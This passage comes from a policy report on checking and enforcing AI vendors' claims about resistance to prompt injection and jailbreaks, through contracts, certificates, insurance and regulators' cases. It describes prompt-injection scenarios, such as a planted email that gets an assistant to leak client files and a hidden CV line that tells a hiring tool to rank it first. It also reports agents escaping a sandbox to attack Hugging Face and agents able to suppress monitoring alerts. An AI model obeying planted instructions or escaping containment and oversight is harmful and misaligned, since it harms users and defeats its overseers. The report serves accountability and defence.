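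The order matters because a vendor that has already seen an embarrassing result can easily find a reason to discount it. Anthropic had defined "universal" before the Fable 5 disputes began, so it did not invent that distinction to dismiss Amazon's report. But only after they began did it publish its detailed list of what the classifiers should and should not block. If it had published the list with the system card, outsiders could have judged Amazon's and Pliny's results against it.

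UK AISI's follow-up, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, gives an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. A safety case is meant to connect test results to a decision. For example, Fable 5's developer might decide in advance not to put the model on general sale if experts find a universal jailbreak in under 100 hours. The system card's summary, "Extremely difficult (though not impossible)", does not commit the company to any decision.

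Reassessment is also necessary because the safeguards change. A search from June doesn't cover the new cyber classifier or the later changes to the rules behind Fable's biology classifier, which Anthropic describes in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

### Invited experts and open challenges

An open challenge can attract far more people than a vendor could hire, but they may not try very hard. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email an AI assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and try to make it leak a secret. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) reports that 6,000 attempts failed, and that Irarrázaval spent $500 on model usage and had a Google account suspended. The assistant had only a few lines of instructions telling it not to obey emails.

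This was an impressive result for such a simple defence, but 6,000 attempts by 2,000 people is an average of three each. In the graphical-interface test that VentureBeat reported, attackers with up to 200 tries usually succeeded against the same model, although their goals were different. Willison thinks that training has made these attacks much harder, but he would still not deploy an assistant where a successful attack could do irreversible damage. He warns that the failed attempts are no guarantee against "someone with a more sophisticated approach".

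A jailbreak found in an open challenge is as informative as one found in an invited search, as long as someone can verify it. A failure to find one is harder to interpret because the organiser may not know who took part or how hard they tried. A vendor that invites experts can check their track records, give them full access and count their hours.

The method of payment also matters, because a prize rewards only success and people tend to give up when success looks unlikely. Anthropic's private bounty for Fable 5 was so difficult that the company continued it with hourly pay to keep participants engaged. The $30,000 advertised for the 2025 challenge comes to about $8 per hour of the participants' combined effort, far less than a professional tester would charge. A criminal who expects to make millions from an attack has a stronger reason to continue, and someone who finds a valuable jailbreak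 may prefer to keep it.

### How much a failed search should count

A failed search is strong evidence only if it would probably have succeeded had there been something to find. Suppose a buyer thinks there is an 80% chance that a competent attacker could find a universal jailbreak within 100 hours. The vendor reports a search that found none. If that search would have found such a jailbreak nine times in ten, the buyer's estimate should fall to

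(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2) ≈ 29%

If it would have found one only two times in ten, the same calculation gives 76%, and the buyer has learned almost nothing.

A buyer needs to know the searchers' skill, effort, access and incentives to judge which case applies. UK AISI had broken every system it had tested by late 2025, which suggests that a long, unsuccessful attempt by the institute would be strong evidence of robustness. A crowd of unknown ability could try to break an older system with a known universal jailbreak, as a qualifying test like the one for adaptive attackers. Without such information, a buyer who reads "1,000 hours" knows how long people tried but not how likely they were to succeed.

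Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours is less reassuring than it sounds, even if the searchers are skilled. If searchers find jailbreaks at a steady rate per hour, the bound used for Opus 5's browser test still allows about one universal jailbreak every 330 hours, or about two weeks of full-time work for a team of four. The rate is unlikely to be steady, because attackers learn. In the 2025 challenge, a forecast based on the first five days would have been too optimistic about the last two.

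In its 12 June statement, Anthropic said that people will probably find universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 eventually, and that it aims to make them very expensive to produce. A buyer therefore needs to know how expensive. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates this cost in dollars. It combines known jailbreak components at random and calculates the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak. Where the search finds none, the paper reports a statistical lower bound on the cost. The bound applies to random search, so an expert who knows which combinations to try might pay much less.

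Anthropic could have made a similar claim about human testers. For example, it could have predicted that three testers who had each broken an earlier Claude model, given API access and hourly pay, would not find a single method within 300 hours that completes eight of ten listed tasks on the June version of Fable 5. UK AISI or a hired company could then have disproved the prediction, and a narrow bypass like Amazon's would clearly not have disproved it.

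## What AI service contracts and insured certificates promise

A vendor that publishes a wrong attack success rate may face only embarrassment. If the vendor warrants the rate, meaning it promises in the contract that the rate is true, the customer also gets a remedy. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic explicitly warrants any attack success rate in its standard business terms. OpenAI makes one promise that might cover the figures in its system cards, but Anthropic makes no such promise.

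OpenAI's Services Agreement replaced its older business terms on 31 May 2025, according to *New OpenAI Services Agreement*, a post on the company's forum. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks companies' terms, dates the current text to 1 January 2026. The version OpenAI agreed for US federal buyers in April 2026 has the same warranty, disclaimer and liability cap as the May 2025 text. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are shorter and promise less.

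| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty about the product | It will match its documentation "in all material respects" | None |
| Most the customer can usually recover | Fees from the previous 12 months | Fees from the previous 12 months |
| Outside claims the vendor covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Notice of changes to the product | Only if they materially reduce functionality | None promised in the main terms |
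| Attacks by customers | No bypassing of safety measures | No jailbreaking or prompt injection for harmful outputs without permission |

### Is a system card "documentation"?

OpenAI defines documentation as whatever documentation it gives the customer "or otherwise makes publicly available". A system card is public and describes the model, so a customer could plausibly argue that the warranty covers it. OpenAI could also plausibly reply that the word means technical instructions. It uses the word that way in its *Service terms* (2026), which require API customers to follow the documentation on its developer site.

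Winning that argument might not help the customer much, because the figures in system cards describe past tests. Even if attackers succeed against GPT-6 Astra 10% of the time in December, the model will still have withstood 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks in OpenAI's test, so the product will still match its documentation.

Anthropic warrants only that it has the authority to sign the contract and that signing won't break its own corporate rules. It provides everything else "as is", and customers must judge for themselves whether the model's outputs suit their purpose.

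OpenAI's disclaimer is also broad. In its older contract, the *Business Terms*, OpenAI expressly declined to promise that use of its services would be "secure". It has since dropped that phrase, but it now disclaims responsibility for third-party content, including any "security failures" that content causes. Indirect prompt injections usually arrive in such content, so the disclaimer seems to cover them.

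OpenAI does promise to follow a separate list of security measures, which begins with controls on staff access such as single sign-on and multi-factor authentication. These keep intruders out of the company's systems, but they don't stop a model from obeying a malicious email. Customers can also request an independent audit report on the company's security controls once a year, but they have to keep it confidential.

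### What a customer could recover after an attack

Suppose a company pays $60,000 a year for an AI assistant that reads its email. A planted message gets the assistant to forward client files to a stranger, and the company loses $2 million in compensation and lost business. Even if the company proves that the vendor broke the contract, it will usually recover at most $60,000, or 3% of its loss. Both vendors also normally exclude lost profits.

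Customers can still claim indirect losses if OpenAI breaks its promises about security measures or confidentiality, but the 12-month cap applies to those claims. Liability is uncapped only in a few cases, such as gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

The company in the example might therefore argue that the leak breached confidentiality, since its emails count as confidential information. But the November 2026 service terms make customers responsible for the actions of OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, and for the content they share. These terms also apply to "related agentic features" and take precedence over the main agreement. OpenAI would have a strong reply if the assistant were a dot or a related agentic feature.

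The company's clients may also sue. Vendors cover some such claims through an indemnity, a promise to pay for claims by outsiders, but OpenAI and Anthropic limit theirs to intellectual property. Microsoft and Google announced similar copyright protection for their generative AI customers in 2023. None of these promises would cover a claim over a leaked client file.

The customer may also have to indemnify the vendor. OpenAI's May 2025 terms require customers to cover third-party claims related to their own applications or content, and the liability cap doesn't apply to indemnities. If a customer's clients sued OpenAI over an application the customer had built on an OpenAI model, the customer might have to pay OpenAI's costs. Anthropic's equivalent is narrower and covers claims about data the customer provided or about uses that break certain rules.

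OpenAI dropped the customer's indemnity for federal agencies, but instead asks the agency to warrant that its applications "will not give rise to any third-party claims" against OpenAI. The customer, rather than the vendor, therefore warrants an outcome, with no limit on the kind of attack or the attacker's budget.

An outsider who refutes a vendor's figure gets nothing from these contracts either. OpenAI expressly rules out rights for third parties. Both companies also send most commercial disputes to arbitration, so the public may never learn of a successful claim.

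### When the model changes

OpenAI may update its services at any time. It must notify the customer only if an update "materially reduces the Services functionality", and the customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave. It is doubtful whether weaker resistance to attack counts as reduced functionality, because the assistant can still read email, search the web and do everything else on its feature list.

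GPT-5.5's scores shifted between April and July for unexplained reasons. If the model itself had changed that much, many customers would have wanted to know, but the contract might not have required OpenAI to tell them.

If OpenAI materially weakens its security measures overall, the customer may end the contract within five business days of the update. OpenAI does not promise to announce the update, so a customer could lose this right before learning of the change. For federal buyers, the five days start when they become aware of the change. Federal buyers also negotiated a much stronger protection, under which no material reduction in the service can take effect without their consent.

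OpenAI accepts no liability for products labelled "preview", "early access" or "beta", so a company that adopts a new model during its preview would have no warranty to rely on even if the system card counted as documentation.

Anthropic doesn't promise in its main terms to keep a particular model version available or to give notice before changing one. It can change the terms themselves 30 days after posting the new text.

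### Permission to attack the product and publish the result

To check a robustness claim, a customer has to attack the product, and the contract may forbid that. OpenAI bars customers from bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations", which is what a successful jailbreak test does. A successful test would therefore put the customer in breach. OpenAI could then suspend the customer's access, and the usual exclusion of indirect damages would no longer protect the customer.

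Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars users from intentionally bypassing the company's guardrails without prior authorisation, such as by jailbreaking or prompt injection. The policy makes an exception for legitimate security research, such as tests of a system the researcher owns, but this appears in a separate section about breaking into computers and networks. The exception does not clearly cover attacks on Claude's guardrails.

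It is unclear whether harmless tests are allowed. For example, a company might hide a line in its own web page telling the assistant to praise turnips, and count how often the assistant follows it. Anthropic's examples concern harmful outputs, so this test may be allowed, but the wider ban on bypassing guardrails could still apply. A careful business would get written permission first.

Vendors have a good reason for these rules. A researcher's attack and a criminal's can look identical in the logs, and anyone who gets caught can claim to have been doing research. A vendor can deal with this by approving named accounts, dates and types of attack in advance.

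Neither company's main agreement specifically bans publishing test results. But OpenAI requires written permission for public statements about its relationship with a customer, which could cover a report that begins "As an OpenAI customer, we found". Permission to test should therefore include permission to publish, perhaps after a short delay so the vendor can fix what the tester found.

### How to bring a published figure into the contract

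Most commercial contracts have an entire-agreement clause, under which the signed documents replace everything the parties told each other beforehand. Both vendors use one. Suppose a salesperson emails a buyer that the attack success rate "drops to ~0", as Anthropic's Boris Cherny said publicly of Opus 5, and the buyer signs the next day. The email is not part of the contract, and the buyer can't enforce it as a contractual promise. (The clause does not stop a regulator from treating a false claim as deceptive.)

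Published figures can fall outside the contract in the same way. Anthropic's contract incorporates several documents, including its usage policy and price list, but not its system cards. OpenAI's clause has the same effect, although the documentation warranty may make some published material part of the contract.

A buyer should put the figure in a schedule attached to OpenAI's order form, which both parties sign and which takes priority over the rest of the contract. Writing it on the buyer's own purchase order won't work, because OpenAI declares any terms there void. Most later changes to OpenAI's standard terms don't apply to an order form signed before OpenAI gave notice of the change. With Anthropic, the buyer needs a written amendment signed by both sides.

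Attaching the system card is not enough, since its figures describe past tests. The schedule needs a sentence about the future, for example:

> Until 31 March 2027, the Service will meet the limit in this Schedule when the agreed tester follows the procedure in this Schedule. This warranty applies despite the disclaimers in the Agreement.

The schedule should also give the tester permission to attack the product and require a new test, or at least notice, when the model or its safeguards change. A failed test may cause no loss that the customer can prove, so a fixed credit is a practical remedy. If the credit were 20% of the annual fee, the company in the example would get $12,000 back. It could also have the right to end the contract with a refund. Cloud companies commonly give credits when their services are offline for too long.

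Few small customers will get such a schedule, since most just click "I agree". A large buyer has more bargaining power, as the federal version of OpenAI's agreement shows.

### What public buyers learn from vendors' written answers

Public agencies often send vendors a questionnaire before they buy. The GovAI Coalition, a group of mostly US state and local government bodies, wrote one called the FactSheet, which has 23 open-ended questions on topics such as training data and performance. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, and assessed 39 completed FactSheets.

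Vendors were fairly good at explaining what their products were for. They disclosed much less about how well the products worked:

- 21 of the 39 FactSheets contained no performance results.
- 18 of those 21 mentioned a measure of performance but gave no number.
- None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset.

One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". An agency can't check that figure without knowing which questions the vendor asked and how it judged the answers. When asked about performance, some vendors reported how much time their product saved, which may matter to a buyer but doesn't measure errors or resistance to attacks.

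The interviews suggest several reasons. The coalition publishes many of the FactSheets in a searchable registry, so some vendors treat them as advertising. Others worry that competitors will use public records requests to learn their methods. Many vendors also build on another company's model and don't know how it was trained or tested. A small firm that sells a permit-checking tool built on GPT can't report an attack success rate that OpenAI has never given it, though it could test its own tool.

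The study covers members of one coalition and doesn't examine robustness claims separately. But its findings probably apply to robustness claims too, because a vendor that won't publish its accuracy is unlikely to disclose how often attackers succeed.

Kuehnert and colleagues still see the FactSheet as a useful way to start a conversation. They advise agencies to follow it with independent audits, trials or tests of their own, and advise the coalition not to certify quality based on vendors' answers alone. The coalition's reviews mostly check FactSheets for completeness rather than accuracy.

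Agencies could also attach the answers to the contract, so that an entire-agreement clause doesn't exclude them. This could backfire with open-ended questions, because a vendor that expects to be held to its answers has a reason to make them vaguer. It would work better with a narrow question, such as how many of 200 tasks an attacker broke with ten tries at each.

### The case against warranting an outcome

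Vendors can argue that nobody should warrant a model's robustness against attackers who can keep improving. If Anthropic had warranted its July coding result for Opus 5 against every future attacker, the stronger version of Shade could have put the company in breach within six weeks, even if the model had not become any worse.

A buyer can ask for a bounded warranty. It might cover attacks by a named program or by human testers with a fixed number of hours, and expire after three months. If the vendor won't offer even that, its published figure is probably less trustworthy than it seems.

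Vendors also can't control what customers do with their products. A customer might switch off a filter, connect the assistant to its payroll system or tell it to follow the instructions in every email. But vendors already write contracts that depend on the customer's configuration. OpenAI withdraws its protection against copyright claims over outputs if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features. Its terms for its government-approved environment require API customers to moderate use and have a person review generated code before it goes live. A robustness warranty could similarly cover only customers who use a reference configuration.

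Chance is a subtler problem. Take the browser assistant with a claimed failure rate of 2%, tested on 500 tasks, where 20 or more failures count as a breach. If the true rate is exactly 2% and the tasks are independent, a test will wrongly find a breach about 0.31% of the time. That is acceptable for one customer. But if 100 customers each run their own test, the chance that at least one of them wrongly finds a breach is

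1 − (1 − 0.0031)^100 ≈ 27%

The contract can require a second, independent test before any customer gets a remedy. This lowers the chance of a false finding among the 100 customers to about one in 1,000. If the true failure rate were 6%, both tests would still show a breach about 96% of the time.

A vendor can reasonably cap compensation, because a new prompt injection could work against thousands of customers on the same day, and no vendor could safely promise to compensate them all in full. Car makers have less of this problem because most engines fail separately, so they can predict roughly how many will fail each year. A buyer can accept a cap and still ask for a testable warranty, since even a modest refund would make the vendor more careful about what it claims.

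### Certificates and performance insurance

A vendor can pay an insurer to take on some of its risk. In 2025 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a San Francisco start-up, launched a certification standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. It linked the certificate to insurance on the theory that an insurer who has to pay for failures will insist on good tests. As originally designed, the standard required outside testers to attack the agent at least every three months. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, was among the early companies to get the certificate and insurance based on it.

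Testing every three months is much better than testing once at launch, but models can change faster than that. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 60 days after Opus 5. A certificate should specify the model version tested and the date of the last test, and it should lapse if the vendor changes the model without retesting it.

A buyer also needs the results behind the certificate. Suppose two agents pass, though attackers broke one in 1% of tasks and the other in 9%. A buyer who sees only the certificates can't tell them apart. And an outsider can't refute a pass unless the certifier publishes the terms of the test.

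Performance insurance compares an AI system's results with a number set in advance. The reinsurer Munich Re has covered the performance of AI systems since 2018. Typically, a vendor guarantees its customer a measured level of performance, and the insurance pays if the system falls short. In 2025, the insurance start-up Armilla launched a policy with Lloyd's insurers for companies facing legal claims over errors by their AI tools. The Financial Times gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%, where the policy could pay because the chatbot had done worse than the insurer originally expected.

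This kind of trigger works for gradual decline, but it may miss an attack. If a chatbot answers 100,000 questions a month and gets 5,000 wrong, its accuracy is 95%. If a planted instruction then makes it leak one client's records, errors rise to 5,001. Accuracy is still about 95%, so a policy that depends on average accuracy would not pay for the leak.

Cover for attacks therefore needs a different trigger. It could be a specific event, such as an agent sending private data to a stranger because of a planted instruction, or a failure rate above an agreed limit in a repeat test. The buyer should also check for exclusions that would undermine the cover, especially those for deliberate attacks, model updates and disabled safeguards.

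The price of such a policy would indicate how likely the insurer thinks a loss is. If an insurer charges $30,000 a year to cover a loss of $1 million, it presumably expects to pay the full amount less than once every 33 years, because otherwise it would lose money on average. The insurer may be wrong, but it has money at stake, unlike the reader of a system card.

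## Regulators' cases over accuracy, security and safety claims

A regulator can act on a misleading claim even when the contract gives the customer no remedy, and it can demand records that customers would never see. The best precedent for a dispute over a published attack success rate is a 2024 case about the error rate of a hospital AI product.

### Texas and the error rate of 1 in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' charts and drafts clinical notes. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. (A hallucination is output that is wrong or misleading. The two limits are the same number written in different ways.)

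After an investigation, the Texas attorney general's office alleged that these figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* notes that the office also alleged the advertising "may have violated" the state's consumer protection law. Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate. The two sides settled in September 2024 without payment, so no court decided whether the rate was right, and Texas did not publish its own rate.

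Suppose this rate counts severe errors per summary. To confirm it under the 5% convention used earlier for Opus 5's browser test, a doctor would have to check about 300,000 summaries against patients' charts without finding a severe error. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work.

Refuting the rate could take much less work. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a review of 5,000 summaries would turn up about five severe errors, whereas at the advertised rate there would be only a 5% chance of finding even one. The review would take about ten weeks. Pieces had announced that its software had written more than 5.4 million summaries, so there were plenty to sample.

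Either exercise requires knowing what counts as severe and what the rate is a share of. The settlement deals with exactly this. It requires what Mondaq's *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* calls "clear and conspicuous disclosures" about the company's metrics. For five years, whenever Pieces advertises a metric for its generative AI, it has to disclose two things:

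- what the metric means
- the method it used to calculate the metric

Pieces may instead hire an independent auditor and keep its advertising consistent with the auditor's findings. It must also tell customers about the product's known limitations and about misuses that could cause harm.

The same terms would improve most of the robustness claims in system cards. OpenAI would have to explain what counted as a successful attack, and how it judged the attempts, when it reported that 0.21% of GPT-Red's attempts on Astra worked. That would help with two of the main faults identified in Chaudhury's audit, ambiguous wording and incomplete procedures. It wouldn't help with the third, lack of access, because the settlement doesn't let outsiders test the product.

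### Evolv, IntelliVision and Workado

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has brought similar cases under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices.

Evolv Technologies sells AI-powered weapons scanners to schools and other venues. In November 2024 the FTC alleged that Evolv had made false claims about how well the scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless items. Inside Global Tech reports that Evolv had claimed its scanners did this more accurately and cheaply than ordinary metal detectors. The FTC's evidence included a 2022 incident in which a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student.

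One missed knife does not refute a claim that scanners catch most weapons. A detection rate also means little without the false alarm rate, because a scanner that sounds for every pupil would catch every weapon. The filters that stopped more jailbreaks by refusing more harmless questions had the same problem.

Evolv settled without admitting the allegations. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), filed in a Massachusetts federal court, bans unsupported claims about the scanners and lets some schools cancel their contracts. Many of those schools had signed multi-year contracts, so the right to cancel was worth more to them than a correction to a web page.

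A week later the FTC announced a case against IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software. Akin Gump's *FTC Continues Efforts Against Deceptive AI Practices* reports that the company had claimed its software was free of racial and gender bias and had one of the highest accuracy rates, allegedly without the evidence to support this. The FTC also challenged IntelliVision's claim that nobody could fool its software with a photo or video of someone else's face.

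That is an absolute robustness claim, so a single photo that fooled the software would have refuted it. The FTC alleged that IntelliVision lacked adequate evidence for the claim, and did not rely on such a photo. The settlement requires the company to have competent and reliable testing before it makes such claims, and to record the dates, methods and results of its tests and the images it used.

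Workado sold a tool to detect whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. In 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, barely better than a coin toss.

The FTC traced the problem to the tool's training. Workado had said the tool learned from a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but according to the FTC its developers had trained it to work well only on academic writing. Prompt-injection figures can mislead in the same way if a vendor tests a coding tool and advertises the result for a mailbox assistant. The order, which became final in August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about its tool's effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence. It also requires the company to keep that evidence and notify customers of the settlement.

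### Evidence before the claim

These cases rest on the substantiation rule, which the FTC set out in a policy statement in the 1980s. A company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. If an advertisement mentions a particular kind of support, as in "independent tests show", the company must have at least that support. Otherwise the FTC decides how much support is enough by weighing factors such as the harm a false claim would do, the cost of testing and how much evidence experts in the field would consider reasonable.

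A true claim can violate the rule. Suppose a vendor advertises that attackers break at most 2% of tasks, but has never tested this. An outsider later runs 500 tasks and finds ten broken, exactly 2%. The vendor still violated the rule because it had no evidence when it published the figure.

This standard differs from falsifiability and is in some ways more demanding. The FTC can win by showing that the vendor's evidence was inadequate, without finding an attack that works. That helps the agency challenge vague claims such as "our model resists prompt injection". If customers would understand that as a factual claim, the vendor needs evidence for what they would take it to mean.

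Expert opinion could matter a lot for AI vendors. Given Nasr and colleagues' results with adaptive attacks, many experts would probably consider a static test inadequate support for a general claim to stop attacks. The FTC could use their opinion against a vendor that had run only static tests, though none of the three cases raised this question.

Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so a researcher or customer who doubts a figure can complain but cannot sue under it. The company must have evidence for its claims but generally doesn't have to publish it, so a robustness claim can satisfy the FTC even if nobody else can check it.

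### The FTC's 2026 demands

On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, to Anthropic and OpenAI. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents about security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. A source told Curi that the inquiry focuses on possible consumer protection violations.

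*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that on 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. People at other AI companies have received such demands too, but the FTC has not named them. Anthropic told prospective investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models.

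The FTC uses these demands to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. It has not publicly accused either company of making a false robustness claim. It may have requested both marketing materials and safeguard records to compare what the companies told customers with what they knew.

Such a comparison could answer questions that the system cards leave open. For example, OpenAI's records should show why GPT-5.5's connector score changed between April and July, and Anthropic's should show how it produced the two different auto-mode figures for Opus 4.8. But customers may never see the answers unless the FTC sues or publishes a report.

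### California's suit against OpenAI

California went further on 16 November and sued OpenAI. The case centres on the July attack on Hugging Face by about 700 of OpenAI's experimental agents. The agents had escaped from a sandbox, a test environment meant to be isolated from the internet.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its testing. OpenAI had said that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure sandboxes. The state says the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face.

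OpenAI does not deny that the attack happened, and published a report on it in August. The dispute is over whether the company's earlier assurances were deceptive and whether its testing practices broke the law. A spokesperson told Boone that the lawsuit seems to single OpenAI out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

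The complaint's introduction concerns how well OpenAI contained its own models, not how well a model withstands an attacker, which is the subject of a robustness claim. It does not challenge any published attack success rate. Still, "secure" is as ambiguous for a sandbox as "resists" is for prompt injection. Even after an escape, OpenAI could defend the word by saying it meant only that it had taken sensible precautions.

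California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Both counts could be accurate if they are based on different definitions of an incident or cover different periods, so the court will need to know what each one includes.

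The possible penalty also depends on how the court counts violations. California wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every proven violation of its Unfair Competition Law. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If each of a million misled users counted as one violation, the total would be $5 billion. The state also wants any profits from the alleged violations and a court order to change OpenAI's practices.

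At least eight other states have sued OpenAI, mainly over ChatGPT's effects on children and other ordinary users. Those cases also include deception claims, but they don't depend on how well ChatGPT resists attack.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Consumer protection law usually applies only after a company says something misleading, but the EU AI Act requires some vendors to make statements about robustness. These requirements, in Articles 13 and 15, apply to "high-risk" systems, such as tools that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. A general chatbot isn't high-risk just because it is powerful, but a hiring tool built on the same model usually is.

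Article 15 requires such systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle. Robustness here mostly means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies. The article covers deliberate attacks under cybersecurity, listing data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidential information. A vendor could therefore meet the Act's robustness requirement with tests that involve no attacker, but would still have to meet the cybersecurity requirement.

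Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the vendor has tested and that users can expect, along with any known circumstances that could affect those levels. These disclosures are close to what a buyer needs.

But the Act doesn't say how to measure resistance to attack. Both articles mention metrics only for accuracy. Suppose an applicant hides a line in a CV telling the hiring tool to rank it first. The vendor has to protect against this where appropriate, but neither article clearly requires it to report how often the attack works, or after how many tries. A sentence such as "the system has a high level of cybersecurity and has undergone testing against known prompt injections" might be enough to comply, even though an outsider couldn't refute it.

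Technical standards are supposed to fill this gap. If a vendor follows a harmonised standard, one that the European Commission has recognised, authorities presume that the vendor meets the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline, and the standards on accuracy and robustness and on cybersecurity were still drafts when the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules in November 2025. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but does not set a date for them.

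The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In 2026, the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until the duties apply, a buyer who wants these figures has to ask for them in the contract.

Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test those models against attack and document the results, as part of managing large-scale risks. The EU's AI Office can inspect that documentation, but the article doesn't require developers to publish an attack success rate.

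### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bans developers of the largest AI models from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how the developers manage that risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their published safety frameworks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from these larger developers.

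The law's narrow definition of catastrophic risk covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, and only if the model contributes in certain ways, such as by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The ban could easily cover a false claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for biological weapons requests, but it probably wouldn't cover a false claim about planted instructions in a customer's email.

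SB 53 applies less clearly to claims about cyberattacks. The relevant part of its definition covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so it may not cover an attack in which a criminal directs a jailbroken model step by step. This could exclude some of the misuse that Fable 5's cyber classifiers are meant to prevent.

SB 53 also exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable at the time. Jan Leike's statement that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak in the 2025 challenge would easily qualify for such an exemption. The FTC's rule is stricter in this respect, because a company can break it without intending to deceive customers.

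Like the AI Act, SB 53 sets no measure of robustness. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, but they choose which attackers to test against and how to count successes. The first page of California's complaint against OpenAI cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public-nuisance law, not SB 53. But the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, so the state could try to use a breach of another law to support its case.

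### Would liability make vendors publish less?

Vendors may object that if regulators can punish them for publishing a wrong number, the safest course is to publish none. The table shows how the two American rules would apply to a large developer's options.

| What the vendor publishes | FTC substantiation rule | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| "Attackers break at most 2% of browser tasks with ten tries" | The vendor needs tests that support the figure | Probably doesn't apply |
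| "Experts found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons in 1,000 hours" | The vendor needs records of the search | Probably applies |
| "Our most robust model yet" | The vendor needs a comparison with its earlier models, unless customers would take this as mere boasting | Applies only if the statement concerns catastrophic risk |
| Nothing about robustness | The vendor has little to substantiate, unless its silence makes another claim misleading | The vendor still has to publish its framework and risk summaries |

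The objection has some force, because a precise figure is easier for a regulator to challenge than a vague boast. The Texas settlement has the same weakness, since Pieces can avoid explaining its metrics by not advertising any. Boone reports that California's complaint against OpenAI cites the company's own October disclosure that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and its November research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at another AI company could reasonably conclude that publishing such reports is dangerous.

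Research on company disclosures to investors suggests that this effect can be real. A 2009 study by Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk found that companies sued by shareholders over their disclosures tended to provide less information afterwards. An earlier study by Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson found that high-technology companies issued more forecasts after the US Congress gave companies more legal protection for them in 1995. Earnings forecasts differ from security tests, but in both cases a company has to decide whether to publish a number that may later be used against it.

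Some evidence points the other way. Dropping the numbers wouldn't have protected Evolv or IntelliVision, because the FTC challenged claims they made in words. California treats the incidents OpenAI did not disclose as part of the deception, so saying less also carries legal risk. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, two weeks after the FTC demanded testimony from its executives, and the system card still had a section on prompt injection. One card is weak evidence, especially since Anthropic probably did much of the work on it before the demand.

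Many vendors are silent for reasons other than legal risk, such as the commercial worries Kuehnert and colleagues heard about in their interviews. Removing legal risk entirely would not make those vendors publish.

Regulators can reduce the danger by distinguishing between kinds of error. Penalizing Anthropic for the wrong Opus 5 figure it corrected in September would discourage other vendors from disclosing their mistakes. A vendor that invents a figure, or keeps advertising one after its own tests have contradicted it, deserves much less leniency. SB 53's good-faith exemption already makes roughly this distinction for catastrophic risks.

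Even if honest errors were protected, vendors could still say nothing. A duty to publish, like the one in Article 13, prevents this, but it needs an agreed measure. Without one, a nervous vendor can comply by publishing a sentence that no test could contradict.

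## Warranties in software security: qmail and breach guarantees

In 1997 Daniel J. Bernstein, a mathematician in Chicago, offered cash to the first person who could disprove his security claim about qmail, a program he had written to receive and deliver email for an organisation or internet provider. He was sick of the security holes in Sendmail, the most popular program of this kind. Fourteen came to light in 1996 and 1997 alone.

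### The 1997 offer

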